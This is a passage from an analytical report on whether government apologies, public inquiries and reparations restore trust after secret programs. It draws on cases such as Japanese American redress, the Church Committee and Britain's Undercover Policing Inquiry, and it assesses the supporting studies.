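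The first survey may have come too late to measure the whole effect, because the government had already promised to apologise. *Victim and Perpetrator Groups' Responses to the Canadian Government's Apology* (Wohl, Matheson and colleagues, 2013) has the same problem. The researchers questioned Chinese Canadians shortly before the apology, telling them that it was coming, and again a year later. Forgiveness fell over the year, which Wohl and colleagues attributed to how little action had followed the apology. The announcement could also have made people more forgiving only briefly. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison group that received no apology.

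In a second study, Blatz, Day and Schryer invented a scenario close to a secret state program. They told 238 Canadian students that one government had encouraged its speed skaters to take steroids, depriving skaters from another country of Olympic medals. Some students read that the Netherlands had cheated Canada, and others read the reverse. All the students read the same apology, but half learned that the guilty government had delivered it at a press conference, and the rest that it was a leaked draft the government had not yet decided to use.

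Canadian students whom the Dutch had cheated rated Dutch people 63 out of 100 when the apology was official and 54 when it was a leaked draft with the same wording. The difference must therefore come from the government's decision to issue the apology. This is the clearest evidence that an official apology can improve how victims see the other side. However, the students rated Dutch people in general, and their ratings did not measure whether they would trust the Dutch government about its next Olympic team.

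Apologies have won goodwill more easily than forgiveness. Blatz and colleagues describe four experiments by Philpot and Hornsey in which Australian students read about old injustices against their country. Those who read that the offenders had apologised were no more forgiving than the rest. Canadian students did become more forgiving after the US defense secretary apologised for an American air strike that had killed Canadian soldiers. The air strike was a recent accident, whereas the Australian injustices were deliberate and long past, so either difference might explain the results. If intent explains them, state apologies follow the same pattern as apologies by job applicants, which did more to repair trust after a mistake than after a lie. Apologies for secret programs would then be less likely to work, because the programs were deliberate.

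In 2008 Harper apologised for the residential schools, where Canada had sent Indigenous children taken from their families in order to assimilate them. According to Facing History & Ourselves' *Are Apologies Enough?*, the Indigenous representatives present mostly welcomed the apology, but other Indigenous people had mixed reactions and some leaders thought it fell short. In *Expectations Among Aboriginal Peoples in Canada Regarding the Potential Impacts*, Bombay, Matheson and Anisman (2013) asked 164 Aboriginal adults what they thought would come of the apology. The participants saw it as a possible first step towards better relations, but most were pessimistic about whether relations would improve.

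Respondents with close experience of the schools, whom the apology was most meant for, tended to perceive more discrimination in the present. People who perceived more discrimination trusted the government less, were less forgiving of it, and expected less from the apology. Bombay and colleagues measured expectations of the apology, not its effects, and statistical links between attitudes cannot prove that one caused another. But the pattern is plausible, because people who think the government is still treating them badly have little reason to take an apology for the past as a sign that it has changed.

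### Backlash among those apologising

Politicians often fear that an apology will anger the majority, and sometimes it does. In *The Impact of Political Apologies on Public Opinion*, Kitagawa and Chu (2021) ran large survey experiments in Japan and the United States that described grievances from the Second World War and randomly varied the type of apology the responsible government offered. Apologies that acknowledged wrongdoing and those that expressed remorse both raised approval of that government in the country that received them.

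In the country that apologised, a backlash was likely among nationalists, conservatives, people who thought some groups should dominate others, and people who did not see the other country as an important partner. Kitagawa and Chu conclude that leaders face a trade-off between winning support abroad and avoiding anger at home.

The researchers measured approval rather than trust, and the trade-off they describe involves two countries. When a government apologises to its own citizens, the people it wronged and the people who resent the apology vote in the same elections, and a president might lose more support from the second group than he gains from the first.

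The head tax apology was better received. Blatz's 2008 thesis reported four studies, one of which became the before-and-after survey of students. He found that when Canadians outside the Chinese community thought the government had not offered an apology and compensation, they liked the idea less than Chinese Canadians did. When they thought the government had offered them, they liked the idea more than Chinese Canadians did. They also thought better of their own group and blamed the system of government less for the tax. Chinese Canadians did not become more forgiving or more reconciled.

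These findings suggest that an apology can protect a government's legitimacy among people it never harmed but do little for its victims. The philosopher Alice MacLachlan notes that many observers dismiss official apologies as "gestural politics", a way for leaders to calm an angry minority without spending anything on its problems. Harper's government did spend money, but the majority still seems to have gained more than the minority.

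### Apology as one step in a sequence

Supporters of official apologies can reply that researchers expect too much of a single speech. The psychologists Wohl, Hornsey and Philpot proposed in 2011 that an apology works only as one step in a longer process, which they compared to a staircase. As the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes it, the offending group first accepts its collective guilt. The two sides then agree on what happened and discuss reparations before the offending group apologises. Afterwards both sides work to give the victims more power. A common failure is to stop at the apology, because by then the offending group feels it has restored its moral standing.

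The best experimental support comes from a study of empathy rather than apology. Nadler and his colleagues had Israeli Jewish students read a Palestinian leader's expression of empathy for the suffering of Israeli Jews, and compared them with students who had not read it. Reading it improved opinions of Palestinians only among students who already trusted them. Conciliatory words seem to require some existing trust, so they are poorly suited to a government that has just lost it.

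The government's response to Tuskegee followed most of the model's sequence. An official panel established the facts in 1972 and 1973, payments began soon afterwards, and the apology came later with a list of further steps. However, the government skipped the first stair by settling the lawsuit without admitting guilt. Participants in the experiment on Clinton's speech knew about the payments and the health care, but trust still did not rise significantly. In Blatz's studies, adding compensation to the apology did not make Chinese Canadians more forgiving. A supporter of the model could reply that the last stair was missing in both cases, and could give the same explanation for the fall in forgiveness that Wohl and colleagues found.

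That answer may be correct, but it makes the model hard to disprove, because after any failed apology someone can name a step that the government missed or hurried. None of these studies varied the order of the steps or gave the follow-up to some victims and not others. Without that comparison, if trust rose only after years of better treatment, it would be unclear whether the apology was needed.

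## Public inquiries into secret agencies and experiments

In the staircase model of apology, the two sides agree on what happened before anyone apologizes. After a secret program, they usually can't agree because one side holds the files. Governments often try to solve this with a public inquiry, a temporary official body that establishes what happened in a particular affair and reports publicly.

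In theory, an inquiry restores trust because outsiders obtain the agency's records, question its staff and publish an account that all sides can accept. These investigators also say who was responsible and recommend changes to prevent a repeat. Citizens who can't check an agency's claims rely on the investigators to do it, so an inquiry works only if people trust the investigators. This is why British governments have so often put judges in charge. The public seems to want the facts above all. When the consultancy Crest Advisory asked people in Britain to rank five purposes of an inquiry, 63 per cent put establishing the facts first, ahead of purposes such as restoring confidence in institutions and assigning blame.

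### Inquiries as a way of avoiding blame

A less flattering view is that governments appoint inquiries to protect themselves. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) collects the arguments for this view. Appointing an inquiry makes a minister look decisive and takes the subject out of daily politics. Public anger has time to fade, and the minister may have changed jobs or gone to the House of Lords before the report appears. The appointment also suggests that the minister had no part in the wrongdoing, and it can block a parliamentary or criminal investigation. If the report is favourable, the government benefits from the presiding judge's reputation for neutrality, which the political scientist Gavin Drewry called "borrowed authority".

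British ministers' decisions about whether to order inquiries into crises fit this view, as fear of blame, press attention and the government's popularity have all strongly influenced them. The law professor Andrew Williams reached a similar conclusion in a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a research charity. According to the foundation's *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system*, he found that ministers alone decide whether to hold an inquiry, though they are often responsible for the institutions it would examine, and that they often order one only when it is "politically expedient".

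A minister who appoints a judge to gain time may still get an honest report, so bad motives alone don't make an inquiry useless. The effect on trust depends on how people react to the appointment and to the findings.

### An experiment on British inquiries

Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested those reactions in July 2004 on 474 people in Britain recruited online. They all read a newspaper-style story about Nerpo, an invented arthritis drug that the Department of Health had approved and later withdrawn. He based Nerpo on Opren, a real drug that the makers' critics linked to 83 deaths.

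In the first experiment, half the readers also learned that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate. This made no difference to how much responsibility they assigned to the minister (p = .95). With roughly 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not a moderate one.

In the second experiment, everyone read a verdict that either cleared the department or criticised its conduct. Some readers were told that the verdict came from the judge's inquiry. Others were told that the same words came from a speech, by the minister if the verdict was favourable and by the leader of the opposition if it was critical. The table shows how unbiased they thought each verdict was, on a ten-point scale.

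| Verdict on the department | From a politician | From the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 3.85 | 4.13 |
| Critical | 3.77 | 6.22 |

Readers considered the judge much more credible than a politician when he criticised the department, but hardly more credible when he cleared it, a pattern Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls conditional credibility. They rated officials' responsibility at 6.97 out of 10 after a favourable verdict and 7.69 after a critical one, but neither verdict had a significantly larger effect when it came from the judge. On this evidence, a minister gains little by having a judge clear his department instead of defending it himself.

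Sulitzeanu-Kenan had 399 people left after excluding those who got simple questions about the story wrong. He then weighted the sample to resemble the electorate, which raised the nominal sample size to 522 and made the results look more certain than they were. But he reports that every significant effect also appeared without the weights.

He found the same pattern in a real inquiry. In 2003 the British government asked a judge, Lord Hutton, to investigate the death of David Kelly, a Ministry of Defence adviser caught up in a dispute over whether ministers had exaggerated the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Commentators praised Hutton's independence during the hearings. After he largely cleared the government in January 2004, 55 per cent of people polled by YouGov called his report a whitewash, and 26 per cent called it judicious and balanced. In the same poll, 54 per cent wanted another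 judicial inquiry, into the Iraq war itself.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggests that people make up their minds early and want an inquiry to confirm what they already think. Alternatively, they may be looking for signs that the inquiry is independent. A judge chosen by a minister has an obvious reason to favour him, so criticism is better evidence of independence than praise. Both explanations fit the table, because most readers already blamed the department. An experiment could test them with a story in which readers start out thinking the department innocent. Readers should then find the favourable report more credible if they want confirmation, but the critical one more credible if they are looking for independence.

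The experiment is a limited guide to secret programs. Its story was about a bad decision rather than a deception, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan measured blame and credibility, not trust in the department. Readers also knew the main facts before the judge reported. After a secret program is exposed, the public may know only a fraction of what happened, which gives an inquiry more chance to change people's minds.

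### The Church Committee

Two American inquiries in 1975 examined the same agencies with very different degrees of independence. The first was close to a textbook case of using an inquiry to avoid blame. About two weeks after Seymour Hersh's story on the CIA's domestic spying, President Ford asked Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to lead a commission on the spying. Ford's aide Dick Cheney had recommended a commission as the best chance of heading off Congress. Before the report came out in June, White House officials removed a long section on plots to assassinate foreign leaders.

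President Ford's Rockefeller Commission did not stop Congress from opening its own inquiry. On 27 January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create the Church Committee, with six Democrats and five Republicans. Over fifteen months the committee interviewed about 800 people and reviewed about 110,000 documents. British reformers in the 1960s had thought politicians unsuitable for this kind of work, partly because the government dominates Parliament. The Senate was in a stronger position because Ford could not choose the committee's members or edit its report.

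The senators still had to bargain for access. William Colby, the CIA director, gave them the "Family Jewels", a file of nearly 700 pages on the agency's possible misdeeds, and Ford dismissed him that autumn. Ford asked the committee to keep its findings on assassination plots secret, but the senators published them in November.

The Senate's Church Committee found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. It also found that the FBI had run a covert program called COINTELPRO to disrupt domestic political groups, and had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. The committee traced abuses through administrations of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's, which made it harder to dismiss the findings as an attack on one party. Still, two of its Republican members, John Tower and Barry Goldwater,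 refused to sign the final report.

The committee's record had gaps because the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had ordered staff in 1973 to destroy the files on MKULTRA, a program of experiments with drugs and other methods of controlling behaviour. Thousands of pages survived in another archive, but the agency didn't find them until 1977, the year after the committee reported.

The public response to the congressional investigations was mixed and grew less friendly. In December 1975 gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens. Defenders of the agency blamed the investigations, although the Church Committee had not named him. The next month the House of Representatives voted 246 to 124 to block publication of its own committee's report on intelligence. Many Americans evidently feared that exposing the agencies was itself harmful.

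The Church Committee greatly improved the historical record, but its effect on trust is much less clear. By revealing new abuses, the senators gave Americans better reasons to distrust the FBI and the CIA, so the more credible their work was, the further trust in those agencies should have fallen at first. The same work might have raised trust in Congress. If trust in the agencies recovered, the cause was more likely the laws and oversight that followed than the hearings, which showed only what the agencies had done before they had to answer to anyone.

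### The radiation committee

Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments also followed a newspaper investigation. In November 1993 Eileen Welsome of the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified patients whom doctors had secretly injected with plutonium in the 1940s to find out how the body handled it. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary responded by promising to open her department's files. In January 1994 Clinton appointed the fourteen-member committee, chaired by the bioethicist Ruth Faden, and told federal agencies to search their records on its behalf.

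Blame avoidance explains Clinton's inquiry poorly. Most of the officials responsible had retired or died, so he had much less reason to limit the search than Ford had.

The agencies gave the committee hundreds of thousands of pages, many previously secret. The committee used them to identify nearly 4,000 radiation experiments that the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracer that were unlikely to have hurt anyone. The committee also documented deliberate releases of radiation into the air. But agencies had lost or destroyed some records, and little more than a brief description survived for many experiments.

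A 1947 memo was especially damaging. In it, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program, ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He did not cite national security. Officials could otherwise have defended much of the secrecy as a Cold War precaution, but the memo showed that some of it was meant to protect the commission from the people it had harmed.

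Unusually for an inquiry, the committee also studied trust directly. Its staff surveyed nearly 1,900 patients at hospitals around the country and interviewed 103 research participants at length. Many of those participants had joined a study because they trusted their doctor or hospital, and some treated the consent form as a formality. This was reassuring about trust in medicine but less so about consent, because the plutonium patients had trusted their doctors too. The committee did not repeat the survey after publishing its findings, so its research can't show whether the findings changed anyone's trust.

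Clinton accepted the report at the White House on 3 October 1995 and apologised to the subjects, their families and their communities. He also set up the National Bioethics Advisory Commission. Most Americans probably paid the speech little attention, because a Los Angeles jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder the same day.

The committee set strict conditions for compensation. It recommended payments where officials had hidden information from subjects or their families to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, and also where an experiment with no prospect of helping the subject had caused physical injury. Only a small group, mainly the families of the eighteen plutonium patients, clearly met the first condition. In November 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for twelve people injected with plutonium or uranium, an average of $400,000 each. Survivors' groups complained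 that most subjects would get nothing, so the inquiry could still disappoint them even though it had established the facts and produced a presidential apology.

### Britain's Undercover Policing Inquiry

In 1968 London's Metropolitan Police created the Special Demonstration Squad, whose officers lived for years under false identities among political activists. A second unit began similar work in 1999. Officers stole the identities of dead children and passed the personal details of thousands of people to MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, according to the Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Hearings Resume*. Some also deceived women into long-term relationships.

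Women whom the officers had deceived did much to expose them. In 2013 a former officer, Peter Francis, said that his superiors had wanted him to find material to discredit the family of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager murdered by a racist gang. The home secretary, Theresa May, announced an inquiry in March 2014. It was due to finish by 2018, according to Police Spies Out of Lives, a group that supports the women, but it did not begin hearing evidence until November 2020.

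Its deadlines have continued to slip. In 2021 the inquiry planned to publish its final report in December 2026, according to the Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *New Spycops Inquiry Timetable* (2025). In early 2026 it was still examining the last years of the original squad, and took evidence from five former officers and fifteen people affected by their work, according to Pump Court Chambers' *Evidential hearings of Tranche 3 Phase 2 of the Undercover Policing Inquiry*. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Undercover Policing Inquiry* lists closed hearings for the autumn, closing statements for February 2027 and another interim report later that year. The chair, the retired judge Sir John Mitting, will then step down, with no successor yet announced and the inquiry into the second unit still unfinished.

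By June 2025 the inquiry had cost £114.3 million. The Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, a critic of the police, says the Metropolitan Police had spent another £70 million on anonymity, redactions and legal defence. The campaign's description of that spending is not neutral, but the inquiry's own costs are large given that it has yet to reach its main conclusions.

Disputes over anonymity took up much of the early years. The police argued that former officers could face harassment or violence, and that they had gone undercover on the understanding that nobody would name them. But people who knew an officer only as a friend or lover can't recognise themselves as victims unless they learn at least his cover name. In March 2018 many of the people spied on walked out of a hearing in protest at how Mitting was handling anonymity. Garden Court Chambers' *Sarah Hemingway questions undercover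 officer at Undercover Policing Inquiry Tranche 3* (2026) gives only cover names for two of the five officers who testified in early 2026. The closed hearings concern officers whose evidence the public will not hear.

Nevertheless, Mitting criticised the police in his first interim report, in June 2023, which covered the squad's early years. He concluded that the squad's results had not justified its methods, and thought it would have ended quickly if the public had known about them. Victims had accused him of favouring secrecy, but his report gave them one of their strongest official statements against the police. Conditional credibility suggests that they should have trusted him more afterwards, but nobody appears to have measured this.

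This case supports both views of inquiries. Mitting has put on the public record much that the police wanted to keep secret. The delay has also spared politicians having to act on his findings. May became prime minister, left the Commons and entered the House of Lords before the inquiry reached the later years of the original squad.

The public might forgive the delay more readily than the victims would. In Crest Advisory's *Inquiries Perspective*, 75 per cent of respondents agreed that an inquiry should be as thorough as possible even if it took longer or cost more than planned, and only 5 per cent disagreed. But the question was about inquiries in general, not one lasting more than twelve years. National polls can't isolate the inquiry's effect on trust in the police, because an officer's murder of Sarah Everard in 2021 and other scandals damaged the Metropolitan Police's reputation while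 the inquiry was under way.

### What happens to the recommendations

A government can accept an inquiry's findings without acting on its recommendations. Inquiries in Britain made 2,625 recommendations between 1990 and 2017, but parliamentary committees fully followed up only six of 68 inquiries, according to QEB Hollis Whiteman's *The future of public inquiries*. The Inquiries Act 2005, which lets an inquiry compel witnesses to give evidence, doesn't require anyone to implement the inquiry's recommendations, an expert told a House of Lords committee in evidence published by UK Parliament.

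That committee published its report, *Enhancing public trust*, in September 2024. The committee said it was inexcusable for a government not to carry out recommendations, particularly ones it had accepted, according to UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024). Witnesses said fewer patients might have died at Mid Staffordshire hospitals if the health service had acted on an earlier inquiry into deaths in Bristol. The committee also heard that the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017, might never have happened if officials had acted on the inquest into a previous fire. The committee wanted a new parliamentary body to track recommendations and hold ministers to them.

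The UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (February 2025) agreed that inquiries had become too slow and expensive, with recent statutory ones taking nearly five years on average. Ministers promised to publish guidance on running inquiries, but they left it to Parliament to decide on the proposed tracking body and would not commit to changing the law. They also rejected the Lords' proposal that, once an inquiry was under way, a minister should need the chair's consent to change its terms of reference, the written limits on what it may investigate. A minister can therefore still narrow an inquiry that could embarrass the government, though the response said ministers would use this power only in extreme cases.

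The government has since begun publishing some of its progress on online dashboards. The Cabinet Office launched one for its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025) in July 2025 and another for the Covid-19 inquiry that November. In October 2026 it added one for the Angiolini Inquiry, which examined how Everard's murderer had been able to work as a police officer. The dashboards make broken promises easier to spot, but the government runs them, so they offer less assurance than the independent monitoring the Lords had asked for.

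Faster inquiries alone would not solve the problem. In *Public inquiry reform must be targeted at the right problems*, McKee and Pannell blame ministers for promising to "leave no stone unturned" instead of choosing between a quick search for lessons and a long forensic investigation. They also say that defensive, badly prepared departments add to the cost. A record 27 inquiries were under way in 2025.

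The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would target defensiveness by placing officials under a legal duty to tell inquiries the truth. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool fans died and the police covered up their own mistakes. The Public Law Project's *The Hillsborough Law* (2026) describes how ministers delayed the bill in January 2026 after an outcry over an amendment on how far MI5 and the foreign intelligence service, MI6, would have to cooperate. The Commons passed it in July after the government agreed to cover the intelligence services, with a "secure process" for sensitive material (Lawless, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, 2026). It had not become law by late October, when PoliticsHome published *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinised enough* (2026).

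Nobody has run an experiment on whether carrying out an inquiry's recommendations restores trust. The Nuffield Foundation warns that failing to carry them out can undermine public confidence, which is plausible, particularly when a government has accepted the advice. While rejecting a recommendation may only be a mistake, a government that accepts one and then does nothing has broken its word, which gives victims who waited years for the truth a new reason to distrust the state.

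## Reparations and the redress of Japanese American internment

A promise to pay victims is easier to check than a promise to reform, because victims know whether they received the money. Reparations are money, services or restored rights that a government gives victims in recognition of a wrong. Redress combines reparations with an apology.

Reparations can compensate people for what they lost, which requires officials to value each claimant's farm, wages or health. They can also acknowledge the wrong itself, in which case everyone who suffered it can receive the same sum without proving a loss. The United States offered Japanese Americans compensation in 1948 and payment as acknowledgment in 1988. *Processing Cultural Trauma* (Nagata, Kim and Nguyen, 2015) explains that many scholars now say "incarceration" rather than "internment" because internment strictly means the lawful detention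 of enemy aliens, and two-thirds of the prisoners were American citizens.

### From property claims to redress

The Japanese American Evacuation Claims Act of 1948 let former internees claim compensation for lost property. It offered nothing for lost wages or the years in camp, and Congress did not apologise. Claimants had to document their losses, but many families had lost their papers as they moved between homes and camps, and the tax authorities had destroyed old records. They filed more than 26,000 claims for a total of $148 million and received $37 million, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *30 Years Ago* (2018). That was a quarter of the amount claimed, or about $1,400 a claim.

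In 1976 President Ford confirmed that Franklin Roosevelt's removal order was no longer in force and acknowledged that the removal had been wrong, but he offered no compensation. Two years later the Japanese American Citizens League, the community's best-known civil rights organisation, set up a committee to campaign for redress. The committee wanted payments, but Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii persuaded it to ask for an official investigation first, according to the National WWII Museum's *Redress and Reparations for Japanese American Incarceration*.

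Congress created the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians in 1980. Between July and December 1981, the commissioners held 20 days of hearings and took testimony from more than 750 people. Activists feared that members of the Japanese American Citizens League would dominate the hearings, and they won translators and an evening session in Los Angeles so that people who spoke little English or had day jobs could testify. Many former internees spoke publicly about the camps for the first time, having barely discussed them even at home. *The Japanese American Wartime Incarceration* (Nagata, Kim and Wu, 2019) reports a survey of more than 400 Nisei, the American-born children of the immigrants, in which half had talked about the camps with their parents fewer than four times.

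In February 1983 the commission concluded that military necessity had not justified internment, and blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria, and failure of political leadership". That June it recommended an apology, $20,000 for each survivor, pardons for people convicted of breaking the curfew and removal orders, and a foundation for research and public education.

Proof of the government's deception emerged while the commission was at work. One of its researchers, Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, found the original version of General DeWitt's altered report. At about the same time, the legal historian Peter Irons found wartime memos in the Justice Department's files. In one, the government lawyer Edward Ennis warned the Solicitor General that keeping the naval intelligence report from the Supreme Court might amount to suppressing evidence. Other documents showed that the FBI and the Federal Communications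 Commission had rejected DeWitt's claims that Japanese Americans were signalling to enemy ships. In 1944, Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote telling the Court that they did not rely on those claims. The War Department objected, and the lawyers weakened the footnote until the justices could learn almost nothing from it.

Three men used these documents to reopen their wartime convictions. Their lawyers, many of them children of internees, filed a rare petition called *coram nobis*, which asks a court to correct a judgment based on a fundamental error of fact. In November 1983 a judge in San Francisco threw out the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had defied the removal order, and later wrote that the government had knowingly withheld information from the courts. In 1984 a judge in Oregon accepted the government's offer to erase Minoru Yasui's curfew conviction, but did not examine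 the evidence. Yasui appealed because he wanted the court to rule on what officials had done, but he died in 1986 before it ruled. Gordon Hirabayashi won his case in 1987.

President Reagan signed the Civil Liberties Act on 10 August 1988. Congress used the act to apologise on behalf of the nation and promise $20,000 to every former internee alive that day. The first cheques went out in October 1990, to the oldest recipients, with a letter of apology from President George H. W. Bush. When the program closed in 1999, the government had paid 82,219 people about $1.6 billion.

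The requirement to be alive in 1988 excluded most of the immigrant generation. Half of that generation had been 50 or older just before the war, so they would have been at least in their late nineties when Reagan signed the law.

### The damage before redress

*The Political Consequences of Ethnically Targeted Incarceration* (Komisarchik, Sen and Velez, 2020) used a survey of 4,153 Japanese Americans from three generations, conducted in the 1960s, two decades before the Act, to measure how internment had affected political attitudes. It counted respondents as distrustful if they agreed that most people in government were not really interested in the problems of the average man. Among people who had been interned, each extra year in the camps was associated with a rise of 4.2 percentage points in distrust, give or take 2.2, or about 17 points over four years. Each extra year was also associated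 with a fall of 3.4 points in the share of people whom others had asked for political advice.

Time spent in camp is an unreliable measure of how internment affected trust, because officials did not assign it at random. They let Nisei who gave the approved answers to a loyalty questionnaire leave early for jobs in the Midwest and East, and sent many of those who gave the wrong answers to a stricter camp at Tule Lake, California. Some of the people held longest were therefore already angry with the government, and would have been more distrustful in the 1960s even if the extra years had done no harm.

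Differences between the camps are better evidence. Officials assigned families mainly according to where they had lived and which camps had room, so a family's politics had little effect on where it was sent. Former internees from camps that had strikes were 8 percentage points more likely to distrust the government than those from other camps, plus or minus 5 points. At Tule Lake, farm workers protested when the authorities refused to compensate the widow of a man killed in a truck accident. The camp's director brought in internees from other camps as strike-breakers.

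However, Komisarchik and colleagues did not find that former internees as a whole were significantly more distrustful than Japanese Americans with no family experience of the camps. The former internees were slightly less interested in politics, by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 3, and internment had no detectable effect on whether they voted. The comparison is imprecise because only about 15 per cent of the sample had neither been interned nor had a relative in the survey who was. The survey also took place some fifteen years before the altered report and the missing evidence came to light, so it can measure distrust caused by the camps but not any further distrust caused by the lie.

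### How former internees rated redress

About fifty years after the war, the psychologist Donna Nagata and her colleagues asked 520 Nisei who had been in the camps how much relief the redress law had brought in various respects, from 1 for "not at all" to 7 for "a great deal". Increased faith in the government scored highest, at 5.18, while reducing negative feelings about the camps scored 3.34 and relieving physical suffering 3.27. Redress had apparently improved their view of the government more than it had eased their pain.

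Women, older people and people with lower incomes reported the most benefit. Nagata and colleagues suggest that the older and poorer respondents may have suffered more in the first place. People who believed more strongly that the world is just also reported more benefit, perhaps because redress can restore a sense of justice only in people who think justice is possible.

The score of 5.18 is the most encouraging figure from any of the main American cases, but it comes with several problems. Nagata's team found its respondents through lists of people who attended camp reunions. The lists probably missed some of the bitterest survivors, including men who had gone to prison for resisting the draft and people whom other Japanese Americans had shunned for their answers to the loyalty questionnaire. A rough calculation shows how many such people it would take to change the result. For the true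 average to be 4, the middle of the scale, they would have to make up 28 per cent of all survivors, and every one of them would have to answer "not at all":

0.72 × 5.18 + 0.28 × 1 = 4.0

That seems unlikely, so the reunion lists may have inflated the score but probably did not create it.

The wording of the question is a bigger worry. The scale ran from 1 (no benefit) to a large benefit, so someone whose faith in the government had fallen since 1988 could only answer 1. Respondents also had to recall how they had felt before the Act and judge how much of any change was due to it. People are not good at this, as the surveys about Tuskegee suggested. Former internees had other reasons to think better of the government by the 1990s. In 1971 Congress had repealed a law that let the government detain suspected saboteurs without trial, and the courts had since cleared three men who had defied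 the wartime orders.

Nagata's team had no comparison group, although the order of payment could have supplied one. The oldest survivors got their cheques first, so researchers could have asked survivors of all ages how much they trusted the government in the summer of 1990, and again a year later, when only some had been paid. If trust had risen more among those with cheques than among those still waiting, the payment and the letter would have been the most likely explanation. Nobody seems to have done this, so it remains uncertain how much of the rise in trust came from the payment and the letter.

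It is also unclear what respondents meant by faith in the government. They may have trusted officials to be honest in future, or only thought the American system legitimate because it had eventually admitted its mistake.

Nagata surveyed 491 Sansei, grandchildren of Japanese immigrants, who had at least one parent in the camps. Among those whose parents had both been interned, 44 per cent agreed that the government could intern Japanese Americans again. Sansei with a parent in the camps were also less confident than other Sansei that the government would respect their rights as citizens. Nagata published these results in 1993, but her later accounts do not date the survey, and it is unclear whether the Sansei answered before or after the Act. The 44 per cent measures the distrust that redress still had to overcome if they answered before it, but if they answered after it, nearly half of those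 with two interned parents remained unconvinced despite the apology and the money.

Even on the second reading, the Sansei would not contradict their parents, because a Nisei woman could credit the government with doing the right thing in 1988 and still expect it to panic in the next war. Nagata and colleagues also describe a 1995 study by Mayeda in which the fourth generation lacked trust in the government much as the Sansei did. Since most of the payments had been made by then, the study suggests that redress did not stop families from passing on their distrust.

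### Apology or money

Nagata's team interviewed 30 of the Nisei at greater length. They said the apology and the admission of wrongdoing mattered most. They appreciated the money but said it could never make up for what they had lost, and they were sad that their parents had not lived to receive it. John Tateishi, who chaired the League's redress committee, likewise wrote that the campaign rested on the principle that the government had violated people's constitutional rights.

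Those answers don't prove that the apology would have worked without the money. The interviewees had received both together, so they could not know how they would have reacted to a letter alone. Other cases allow only rough comparisons. Campaigners were not satisfied by the 1948 payments, which came without an apology, or by Ford's 1976 statement, which came without payments. But the 1948 payments were also small and late, and Ford's statement was a proclamation, not an act of Congress. At Tuskegee, too, the apology came long after the money.

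Experiments can separate the effects of apology and compensation. *Walk the Talk* (Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies, each with 100 Americans recruited online. Participants read sixteen short stories, each about a prominent person who had done something prejudiced. In one, a famous musician had underpaid the only technician of colour on her staff. She then apologised, gave him a bonus for his lost wages, did both, or carried on planning her tour. The table gives average ratings of these responses on a scale from 0 to 6.

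| What people rated | Neither | Apology only | Reparation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (first study) | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Sincerity and remorse (second study) | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Practical impact (second study) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

In the top row, an apology alone improved the score by 1.3 points and reparation alone by 1.8, but the two together improved it by only 2.2, so their effects partly overlapped. Once the offender had offered reparation, an apology barely improved people's view of the practical impact, but it still made the offender seem more sincere.

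Szanton and colleagues conclude that reparation plays a particularly important part. This result is partly built into their measures, because the quality and impact scores both included a question about the response's financial cost, and a bonus costs more than an apology. The sincerity score had no such question, and on it apology alone and reparation alone did equally well. In the third study, apology had the larger effect on sincerity. The stories also favored reparation, because the musician who paid the bonus promised to correct the technician's salary and look for other racial pay gaps on her team. Readers were therefore judging money and reform together.

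The stories did not involve a state, and their readers were not the victims and did not rate trust. Still, the results fit what the Nisei said better than they first appear to. An apology scored at least as well as money on sincerity, which matters most to someone deciding whether to believe a government again.

Money probably matters to trust mainly because it makes the apology believable. Economists and biologists call this a costly signal, an act that persuades because it demands more than an insincere party would give. Szanton and colleagues cite experiments by Ohtsubo and Watanabe in which people considered costly apologies more sincere, and one by Skarlicki and colleagues in which a player who sent an apologetic message with an unfair offer of money provoked retaliation. The 1948 law had a similar weakness, since it offered former internees a quarter of what they claimed and included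 no apology.

A government that apologises today may have to pay more than Congress offered in 1988 to seem equally sincere. The law professor Eric Yamamoto wrote in *Racial Reparations* (1998) that Japanese American redress had set off a spate of apologies for racial injustice around the world. In an experiment by Okimoto and colleagues, people reminded of the recent flood of public apologies were more likely to expect an apology and less likely to find it satisfying.

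The theory is weaker when the apologiser is a state. Unlike a musician who pays out of her own pocket, the members of Congress who voted for redress were spending taxpayers' money. Any personal loss they faced was political, and its size depended on how many of their voters objected.

### Whether payment cheapens suffering

Some Japanese Americans opposed seeking money because they thought it would cheapen what they had endured. Others feared a white backlash or did not want to risk another rejection. Opponents were a minority. Nagata and colleagues put support for seeking reparations at about 80 per cent across several surveys.

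The objection has some experimental support. In the first two *Walk the Talk* studies, readers judged the original offence slightly less severe and intentional when the offender made reparation. In the second study, the score was 4.1 when the offender did nothing and 3.7 when the offender paid without apologising, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. An apology had a similar but smaller effect in that study, so the problem is not limited to money. A generous response seems to make observers think a little better of the offender, and then of the offence.

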